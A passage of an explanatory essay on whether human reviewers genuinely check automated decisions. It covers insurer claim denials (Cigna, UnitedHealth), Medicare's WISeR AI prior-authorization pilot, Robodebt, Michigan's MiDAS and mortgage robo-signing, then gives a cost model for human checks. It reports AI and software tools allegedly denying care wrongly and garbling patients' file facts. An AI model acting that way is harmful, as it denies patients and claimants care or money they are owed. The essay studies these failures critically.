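The workload limit is unlikely to hold back further increases. If all 94.7 cases were reviews of the gallery alone, they would count as 47 slides, less than half of the legal maximum for a full day. The true figure is higher because some cases also got a manual review, but the study had no record of how many. The pathologists' caseload grew much faster than the cytotechnologists'. The federal limit covers pathologists only when they are the first to examine a slide, so it sets no maximum for cases a cytotechnologist has already flagged as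 abnormal.

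## Do insurers' doctors really review the denials that software proposes?

Health insurers employ doctors, called *medical directors*, to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer can deny it on medical grounds. One medical director at Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. There was no legal limit on that number, unlike the number of slides a cytotechnologist can examine.

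In *claims review*, the insurer decides whether to pay for treatment the patient has already had, so a wrong denial can leave the patient with a bill. In *prior authorization*, the doctor's office has to ask the insurer before treating the patient, so a wrong denial can delay or prevent treatment. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) describes prior authorization as a request for "provisional affirmation of coverage". In both processes, software can approve simple cases alone, so the human check mostly applies to denials.

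### What an insurer gains from a denial

For the insurer whose software processed cases for $50 each, cutting a review from ten minutes to two saved $8 in labour. A denial also saves the price of the treatment. An exam board doesn't profit when its markers miss an error, but an insurer that wrongly denies a $350 blood test keeps the $350 unless someone appeals. The insurer also pays the reviewer. (In many workplace plans the employer pays the claims and the insurer only runs the plan, so the employer gets the saving first.)

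Let T be the price of the treatment, r the cost of a review, a the share of denials that patients appeal, h the cost of handling an appeal, and s the share of appeals that succeed. The insurer's average gain from a denial is:

T − r − a × (h + s × T)

A shorter review reduces r and can also make it profitable to deny claims that the insurer used to pay. Suppose a test costs $135, a full review and an appeal each cost $200, 5% of patients appeal and 80% of those win. With a full review, denying a claim costs the insurer about $80 more on average than paying it. With no review, denying it saves about $120.

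### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, former Cigna executives said that a nurse and then a medical director normally looked at a claim before the company denied it. This review could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for an inexpensive test was cheaper than reviewing the claim. Cigna then built PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which lists the conditions for which it accepts each test. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for denial and a medical director signs the denial.

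Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after considering the change in 2014. It had been paying for these tests without review, and it estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Having doctors read those files at $200 a review would have cost about $3.6 million.

Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 70 doctors working full time for those two months. At the recorded average, the doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, even if they spent no time on the rest.

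Cigna called ProPublica's account "biased and incomplete". Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* summarises its later, fuller reply. Cigna says PxDx is a simple tool, more than ten years old, that uses no AI or algorithms and covers about 50 common, cheap services. It says the tool pays correctly coded claims automatically and sends the others to a doctor for individual review. It also says that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims and come after treatment, and that most of the patients pay nothing extra.

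Cigna is probably right that PxDx isn't AI in the usual sense, since comparing codes with a list requires no machine learning. But a more advanced tool would raise the same question about what the doctor does. Cigna says that doctors receive up to 50 claims at a time, and a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting 50 took ten seconds. The two accounts agree about the batches but not about whether the doctor judged each claim. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

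A denial can be right even after a very short review. If the list is medically sound, reading the file will rarely change the outcome, but it will for some patients. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only about 5% to appeal a PxDx denial.

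Cigna members sued the company in California in July 2023. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge ruled partly for Cigna in March 2025, accepting its evidence that three of the plaintiffs had no claims denied through PxDx. The judge let other allegations proceed and gave the plaintiffs time to amend their complaint. The health plan promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was interpreting the plan and did not determine how carefully Cigna's doctors had worked.

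### UnitedHealth's predicted discharge dates

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a similar lawsuit over software that does make predictions. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which compares patients leaving hospital with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care in a nursing home or at home. The company used it for *Medicare Advantage* plans, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare coverage. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed.

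UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions. It said the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But managers can turn a guide into a rule by treating departures from it as mistakes. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had set staff a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day prediction, that is a margin of less than five hours. Employees with such a target might have the time and skill to spot a bad prediction but still have little freedom to act on it.

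According to CEPR, a progressive think tank, a Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS had disproportionately denied requests for care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth said that the report mischaracterised its practices and ignored federal criteria that call for closer scrutiny of this care. Automation, stricter policy and weaker requests could all have contributed to the increase, and the denial rates don't show how long doctors spent on each case.

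In February 2025 the Minnesota judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had followed them. As in the Cigna case, the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### Medicare hires the software companies

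Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely used prior authorization until January 2026. CMS then began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private company (the *vendor*) uses AI to review requests for 13 services, such as spinal injections for back pain. Doctors can skip the request, but their claims are then reviewed before Medicare pays.

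CMS had reason to want more checks. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that spending on skin substitutes, one of the services, had risen by nearly 700% in two years, and that government investigators had warned of fraud. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every denial, and lets doctors resubmit a denied request as often as they like.

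Unusually, a WISeR vendor earns a percentage of the savings from requests that never lead to a paid claim, as PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* explains. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports an allegation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that the share can reach 20%. Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reprinted on congress.wiki (2026). Those contractors therefore have little to gain from a denial.

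The scheme also has features that discourage wrong denials. Vendors pay for processing all resubmissions, receive only one payment per patient, and can lose their contracts if CMS's audits find too many errors, according to a question-and-answer sheet published by Warren County in New Jersey. The National Law Review adds that CMS withholds payment for up to a year when a doctor resubmits a request, and takes the money back after a successful appeal. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) says CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, so some of these details may be out of date.

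Suppose a vendor receives 20% of the price of a $1,000 procedure if its denial stands, and each clinician's review costs it $50. If the software approves the request, the vendor earns nothing. If a clinician denies it and the doctor gives up, the vendor makes $150. If the doctor resubmits and wins after a second review, the vendor loses $100. Denying requests is profitable on average as long as doctors overturn fewer than 60% of the denials. The vendor earns most when nobody contests a denial, which may be because the request was unjustified or because the doctor's office was too busy.

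### What the records revealed

EFF sued CMS for documents about WISeR and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. According to EFF, the documents show that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. Low scores for quality reduce a vendor's pay by only 5% to 10%. A vendor that lost 10% of its pay for careless denials could make up the loss if those denials increased savings by about 11%. The risk of losing the contract may be a stronger deterrent.

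*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced another 800 pages of records in October. They included CMS's warnings to four of the six vendors, which are described in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the vendor was supposed to decide within three days. CMS questioned Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and its pattern of denials. The vendors that replied in writing mostly blamed the rushed start, and one said its technical problems hadn't affected clinical review.

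In Ohio, the vendor told CMS a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was. That would also have made its check a formality, though one that favoured patients.

*EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that EFF doubts the vendors' clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software. But EFF's account of the September records gives no review times to compare with Cigna's 1.2 seconds. It is also unclear who decides. CMS says the vendors' clinicians do, but an anonymous engineer at one vendor told Think Global Health that CMS employees make the final decision (*AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*).

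Some denials suggest that nobody read the file properly. An Oklahoma radiologist told Tahir that he had written four times that a patient had no numbness, and the vendor denied the request because of numbness. An Arizona doctor requested an injection in a patient's neck and got a denial about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI invented or garbled the facts, though the head of Oklahoma's vendor said he had not heard of any such cases. A person can also make these mistakes, but a clinician who compared the denial with the file should have caught them. These few anecdotes don't show how common such mistakes are.

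### Texas may have a working check

The most encouraging figures come from Texas, where the vendor is Cohere Health. About 62% of requests received initial approval, and the figure rose to 84% after physician review. So about 58% of the requests not approved at first (22 of every 38) were approved later.

How to interpret these figures depends on when the physicians stepped in. If they reviewed the 38 requests before Cohere issued any denials, they prevented 22 denials. If they reviewed them only after doctors' offices resubmitted, those 22 patients had already been denied once.

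The first explanation is more likely. West writes in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* that a clinician in Texas must review a denial before Cohere issues it, and that resubmission and a call with another doctor are separate, later steps. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) also describes a physician review after an initial "non-authorization". But PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* says that 62% received approval "on the first submission", which could mean some of the others needed a second. Both take the figures from Washington Post Intelligence, so they don't confirm each other.

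If the physicians did review first, they weren't rubber-stamping denials, because they approved most of the requests that reached them even though their company earns money only from denials. There is no sign of anything similar in Cigna's records.

However, some of the 22 approvals may not have corrected a mistake by the software. In Medical Economics' *'AI is never used to deny care'* (2026), Cohere's chief medical officer says that its AI never denies care and that many denials happen because a request lacks information. If so, the software may only have referred to physicians the cases it couldn't approve, and some of the approvals may have followed a phone call or the arrival of a missing scan. The physicians would still have been useful, but the 58% would not be the AI's error rate.

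The chief executive of Humata, Oklahoma's vendor, told Think Global Health that its system approves 88% of requests immediately and sends the other 12% to a physician and nurse. But Tahir reports the 88% as a share of the requests whose clinical data support approval. If Tahir is right, the software failed to recognise about one in eight requests that met the rules, and more than 12% of all requests went to human reviewers.

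Patients can wait longer for care even if a reviewer eventually catches every wrong denial. The Office of Senator Cantwell's *WISeR Snapshot Report* describes a man in Washington whose back pain kept him housebound. WISeR denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the request. Doctors can ask to discuss a denial with another clinician, but some reported waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone to book the call, according to a letter from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026). She and her colleagues asked CMS how often that clinician shares the treating doctor's specialty.

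### Congress tries to stop it

In May 2026 the GAO found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. The finding gave opponents a faster way to force a vote, and Democrats introduced a resolution to repeal the programme. In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the resolution.

Some Republicans also had doubts. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee backed a ban on federal spending on WISeR (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). That bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. A new spending bill could therefore end the pilot, but Congress dropped a similar ban from the final version of the previous year's spending law.

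Repeal would restore the old rules in six states. It would not affect Medicare Advantage or other private insurance, where prior authorization is far more common and some states have passed laws requiring a clinician to make the decision.

### Counting appeals

Insurers denied at least one in eight standard prior authorization requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans and individual insurance marketplaces. Rates among large insurers ranged from 2% to 25%, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). UnitedHealth had the highest rate in Medicare Advantage, at 17%. A low rate may reflect careful reviewers, generous rules or approval requirements for routine care that nobody would deny.

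Changes in the approval rate can also mislead, because the rate can fall without any reviewer becoming stricter. CMS planned to start exempting WISeR doctors from review in July if vendors approved at least 90% of their requests. If vendors approve 48 of 50 requests from doctors who qualify and 30 of 50 from other doctors, the overall approval rate is 78%. It drops to 60% once the qualifying doctors are exempt and their requests are no longer counted.

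Critics of insurers often cite successful appeals instead. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). The success rate was 81% in 2024, according to POZ's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization*.

So of 1,000 denials, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 of those appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal exposed a wrong denial and all the other denials were correct, about 10% were wrong. If the 883 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong, the share was about 98%. As with the exam appeals in Texas, people tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, so the true share should be well below the 82% success rate, but we can't narrow it down much further from appeals. Even 10% could be too high if some appeals succeeded because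 of new documents. The allegation about nH Predict has the same weakness.

An independent review of a sample of denials avoids the problem. Federal investigators reviewed Medicare Advantage denials this way and reported in 2022 that 13% should have been approved, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare's new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*.

Such a review could also turn the Texas figures into a detection rate. If physicians reviewed the 38 requests before any denial went out, and were right to approve 22, they caught at least 58% of the wrong denials (22 of 38, if all 16 denials they signed were wrong) and possibly all of them. If 13% of the 16 were wrong, as in Medicare Advantage, they missed about two and caught 91%. CMS already audits WISeR vendors' decisions against Medicare's rules, so it could calculate each vendor's actual rate by including a random sample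 of uncontested denials in those audits.

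## What happened when governments and banks cut back case-by-case checks?

An insurer saves money when it wrongly denies a claim, and a benefits agency can collect money when it wrongly decides it has overpaid someone. Australia and Michigan each stopped having staff investigate suspected overpayments before demanding repayment. American mortgage companies still had a person sign the documents for every foreclosure, but some signers didn't read them. All three practices ended in scandal, and the resulting inquiries and lawsuits documented in detail what went wrong.

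### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared these reports with the yearly figures that employers sent to the tax office. Staff investigated the most serious mismatches, about 20,000 a year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described this work in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to say what they had paid and when.

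Officials wanted to pursue far more people than this process allowed. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation of six people's conduct, quotes officials' emails. In November 2014 a manager wrote that the latest year's data had produced 260,000 mismatches, while the department had the staff for about 30,000 reviews a year. The department also had 866,857 unexamined mismatches from three earlier years, which would have taken about 29 years to clear at that pace. A briefing for ministers called the existing reviews "staff intensive" and estimated that a digital process would bring in A$1.2 billion. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, became the largest part of a 2015 budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

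The new process spread the income an employer reported evenly over the period the employer gave, which was often the whole year. Suppose someone is out of work for half the year, correctly reports no income for those months, and then earns A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so this person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits.

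People could correct the figures online, but if they didn't respond, or only confirmed the yearly total, the system used the average to calculate a debt. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to force people to reply online. In its own pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

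Human approval would not have fixed this, because an officer who saw only the average from the tax data could not have told a false debt from a real one. Under the old process, officers gathered new evidence before raising a debt. When staff ran an early version of the scheme by hand in 2015, they too relied on the tax data if someone failed to respond.

The department had warnings before it started. In November 2014 policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, concluded that averaging did not comply with the law and could produce wrong debts. Their lawyers raised a similar concern in December. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the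 proposal was being prepared. It also found that in 2017 a second official had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government.

In September 2016 the scheme went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as staff used to review in a year. By December newspapers were running many stories about false debts, yet the government kept averaging for almost three more years. In April 2017 the Ombudsman said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average could not prove that someone had been overpaid, but the department corrected only those cases. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them.

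Two people then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the second case, the court declared that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and in November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts that way.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts that others had not yet paid. The scheme cost about A$971 million to build, run and wind up, and saved A$406 million, for a net loss of A$565 million, according to Royal Commission figures quoted by the prime minister in the Australian Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Some of the A$971 million went on labour the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

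The expected savings may never have been realistic. Staff had already been reviewing the most promising 20,000 cases each year, and the Royal Commission thought these had probably yielded most of the money. Officials had treated every remaining mismatch as worth pursuing.

Compensation has since added to the loss. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia (2026) approved a new settlement, under which the government will pay A$475 million to people harmed by the scheme. With legal and administrative costs, the total could reach A$548.5 million, which would bring the net loss to about A$1.1 billion. The New Daily (2026) puts the figure at more than A$2.4 billion, which probably includes the roughly A$1.75 billion in debts that the government refunded or cancelled. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose an individual assessment will start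 receiving payments in mid-2028, 13 years after the pilots.

These totals leave out much of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts.

### MiDAS

Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of fraud, rather than of owing money as in Robodebt. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Before then, staff decided whether a suspicious claim was fraudulent. This takes some judgement, because a claimant and an employer can give different dates or amounts without either lying.

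The agency cut staff around the time of the change. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reports that state officials said MiDAS was saving money, streamlining the process and rooting out fraud. An agency spokeswoman later told Northern Express that the aim was to free up resources for people who qualified for benefits.

MiDAS looked for claims where the claimant's information didn't match the employer's, and could then issue a finding of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). Claimants had to repay the alleged overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much owed $5,000 before interest. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days could lose wages and tax refunds without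 a court hearing.

Claimants' lawyers and the press drew attention to the false accusations. Government Technology reports that appeal judges' rulings and internal records pointed to problems with the system's data. The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. More than a year later, it announced that most of the findings it had re-examined were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the share as 93%, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying counts.

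That first review was about cases that the computer had decided alone. The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 more in which the computer had identified the fraud but staff had some involvement, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). When the whole exercise ended in August 2017, the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000, as WKAR (2017) reported. If those totals include the first review, the results for the other cases follow by subtraction:

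| | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| All other cases | about 39,600 | about 23,000 | about 58% |
| Total | about 62,000 | about 44,000 | about 70% |

So the agency reversed well over half of the findings even in the group that included cases with staff involvement. Those staff may have lacked the time or information to question the computer's flags. But the figures can't show what share of false accusations staff caught, because they leave out any that staff stopped. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant had been paid correctly. Some claimants may have been overpaid through an honest mistake, and the agency may have reversed some findings because the file contained too little evidence either way.

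According to WKAR, none of the people in these cases had appealed. The agency would therefore have been badly wrong to take the lack of appeals as evidence that its findings were accurate.

Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people and agreed to refund $20.8 million. Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, about 3,000 of those accused waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a $20 million settlement. That was more than ten years after MiDAS began.

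The agency now requires staff to review every accusation of fraud, but a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that people with similar problems were still calling every day.

### Robo-signing

Australia and Michigan produced false accusations on a large scale with simple software, and the American mortgage industry did so with hardly any. In many states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose on a home. The company that manages the loan, called a *servicer*, submits a sworn statement about the debt, and whoever signs it is supposed to know that the facts are true.

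Jeffrey Stephan led the document team at GMAC Mortgage, a large servicer owned by Ally Financial. His job was to read foreclosure documents and make sure they were accurate and legally justified, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. In June 2010 he testified in a Maine case that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* recounts that neither he nor his team had verified the information in them. A Chase employee testified that she lacked personal knowledge of what she was signing but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

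The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* defines robo-signing as a small number of people signing a large number of foreclosure documents. Testimony about the practice came after the housing crash had caused a surge in foreclosures, so it doesn't show how carefully people read the documents when there were fewer of them.

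It also doesn't show how much GMAC hoped to save, but a rough estimate is possible. At 8,000 documents a month, a full-time signer has about 72 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,330 hours a month, the work of roughly eight full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that comes to $5 a document, which is very little compared with the price of a home. Either GMAC did not think the reading was worth even $5, or it cared more about getting through the backlog quickly.

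A lawyer challenging one foreclosure exposed the practice by questioning Stephan under oath. The transcript, Mother Jones' *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan*, shows that he had already given depositions in other cases. In September, about three months after the Maine deposition, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states. A homeowner who didn't contest a foreclosure would have had no chance to ask who had read the file.

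GMAC defended its wider record in a statement that National Mortgage Professional published as *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010). It said it had permanently changed the terms of more than 220,000 loans since 2008 to help people keep their homes, and that it began foreclosure only after many months of missed payments. Many of the foreclosures may therefore have been justified, but a court could not tell which ones from the signature of someone who hadn't read the file.

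Dubious paperwork continued after the scandal. ProPublica later found that GMAC was still relying on documents Stephan had signed. In one case, a GMAC employee proposed swearing that the company had lost a document that had never existed.

In February 2012 five large mortgage servicers, including Ally, settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. Most of that was relief for borrowers, such as reducing what they owed, and the settlement also covered other abuses. The figure is therefore much too high an estimate of what unread documents cost.

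### Did tight budgets cause these failures?

The evidence is strongest for Robodebt. The officials who designed it complained that reviews took too much labour, and the government counted the expected proceeds in its budget. The Royal Commission called keeping people away from staff "vital to the anticipated savings". But the officials' main aim was to recover debts, and cheaper processing made it possible to pursue them. Politics mattered too. Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", which might have appealed just as much to a government with a budget surplus.

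Michigan officials described lower costs as a benefit of MiDAS, and the staff cuts are consistent with a wish to save labour. But neither fact establishes why the agency let the computer accuse people of fraud without a review. Unemployment was also falling as the economy recovered, which would have reduced the need for staff anyway. The fourfold penalties gave the state a separate financial reason to welcome more findings of fraud.

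Cost pressure plausibly contributed to robo-signing, but the testimony contains no direct evidence that it did. The signers had an enormous number of cases, and their employers did not provide enough people to read them. A company can let that happen without deciding to save money on checking.

How quickly each practice ended depended partly on whether it could continue after one successful challenge. Once Stephan had admitted that he didn't read what he signed, lawyers could challenge every document with his name on it. Australia's department, however, could cancel the debt of anyone who complained effectively and keep collecting from everyone else. In the first of the two Federal Court cases, it recalculated the woman's debt as zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling on averaging.

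None of this reveals how often cutting a check leads to disaster. An agency whose staff keep investigating cases properly gives a royal commission nothing to investigate, and neither does one that drops a useless check without harming anyone. Australia's earlier process is an example of a check that may have held. For decades, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, experienced staff used averaging only with particular care, after looking for better evidence, and there were apparently few overestimates or complaints. Few people would have heard of that process if its replacement hadn't failed so badly. (Michigan is a reminder not to make too much of the lack of complaints.)

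### What agencies publish about their reviewers

Regular figures on review times and detection rates would let researchers study ordinary performance as well as scandals. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for technical problems, fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendation does not cover how long staff spend on each case or how many errors they catch.

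American immigration authorities publish little about how officers check the output of AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight of AI systems that affect people's rights, and describes the systems' outputs as advisory. But *Invisible Algorithms*, an analysis by the law firm BMD, points out that the department doesn't disclose how often officers override automated flags, whether they must examine the documents themselves, or whether any audit has measured how long they spend on a case after the software has processed it.

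If the department did publish an override rate, it would still need careful interpretation. Frankel (2026) writes that when a risk-assessment tool recommended releasing people from immigration detention, officials overrode it or altered it to recommend detention more often. Overriding the tool would raise the override rate, while altering it would lower the rate, because officials would then agree with more of its recommendations. Neither change in the rate would show whether officials had become better at deciding whom to release.

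## When is it right to do without a human check?

Before Robodebt, Australian officers looked for new evidence before they raised a debt, so their checks could catch errors that income averaging could not. Other checks catch so few errors that the money spent on them would do more good elsewhere. A check can also do harm, even if it costs nothing, because a reviewer who can change an output can make a correct one wrong.

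### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, q the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and L the harm that each error would have done. Reviewing a case then prevents p × q × L of harm on average. The reviewer also wrongly changes a share F of the correct outputs, causing harm H each time, and the review itself costs r. So:

value of a review = p × q × L − (1 − p) × F × H − r

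A human check is worth keeping if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes plus the cost of the review. Suppose an error does $1,000 of harm, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors but also changes 1% of correct outputs, at a cost of $500 each. If a review costs $5, the check is worth keeping when more than about 1.7% of outputs contain errors.

| Average per case | 2% of outputs wrong | 0.5% of outputs wrong |
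|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $12.00 | $3.00 |
| Harm from wrong overrides | $4.90 | $4.98 |
| Cost of the review | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Value of the review | $2.10 | −$6.98 |

The check breaks even when about 1.65% of outputs are wrong. Better software can push the error rate below that point even if the reviewer performs as well as before. At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer prevents $3 of harm per case and causes nearly $5, so the check would be a mistake even if it were free. An agency with a million such cases a year could drop the check, save $5 million in labour and reduce the harm from wrong decisions by about $2 million.

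Under this rule, a hurried check does worse than either a careful check or none. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, if a manager halved the review time, the cost would fall to $2.50, but the reviewer would then catch only 30% of errors and still spoil 1% of correct outputs. Compared with no review, the hurried check would lose $1.40 a case, whereas the full review gained $2.10. A budget cut is most likely to produce hurried checks, because the organisation can shorten reviews without announcing it.

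The rule justifies dropping a check only if L includes the harm to patients, pupils and claimants. If an insurer counts only its own losses, a wrong denial may appear as a gain. The rule also requires measured values for q and F, and an organisation that knows only its override rate has neither.

### Does a person improve on the machine?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on whether people and AI do better together than apart. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

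People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, using only the better of the two would have been more accurate.

The average hides an important split, which shows up in two tasks that one research team ran with the same design:

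| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected far more answers than they spoiled. The same pattern held across the experiments. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

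These were mostly laboratory tasks, the results varied widely, and the AI systems used are several generations old. But if the pattern still holds, better AI moves more tasks from the bird case to the hotel case.

Medical diagnosis may be one area where it is right to do without a human check. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science* in October, in which doctors and a system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, and doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

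The doctors were generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), and a hospital would usually send its hardest cases to specialists. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The scores compare doctors with the AI and do not measure how well doctors would review its diagnoses.

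The break-even rule gives an idea of what that reviewer would need. If a wrong override does as much harm as a missed error, and the review is free, reviewing helps only when:

q / F > (1 − p) / p

With 17% of diagnoses wrong, the right-hand side is about 4.9, so the doctor must correct wrong diagnoses at nearly five times the rate of making right ones wrong. At a 1% error rate, the required ratio is 99. A doctor who solves 36% of such cases alone might not reach even the ratio of 4.9, since correcting a diagnosis takes more than suspecting that it is wrong. A specialist might reach it, and would have plenty to correct with 17 errors in every 100 cases.

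AI does not always make better decisions than people, even people whose judgement critics distrust. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) analysed a randomised trial that gave American judges a computer's risk assessment in some bail cases. The assessments did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, but letting an algorithm decide alone would have made them worse. An agency therefore has to compare human and AI decisions on its own cases before choosing which to do without.

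### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

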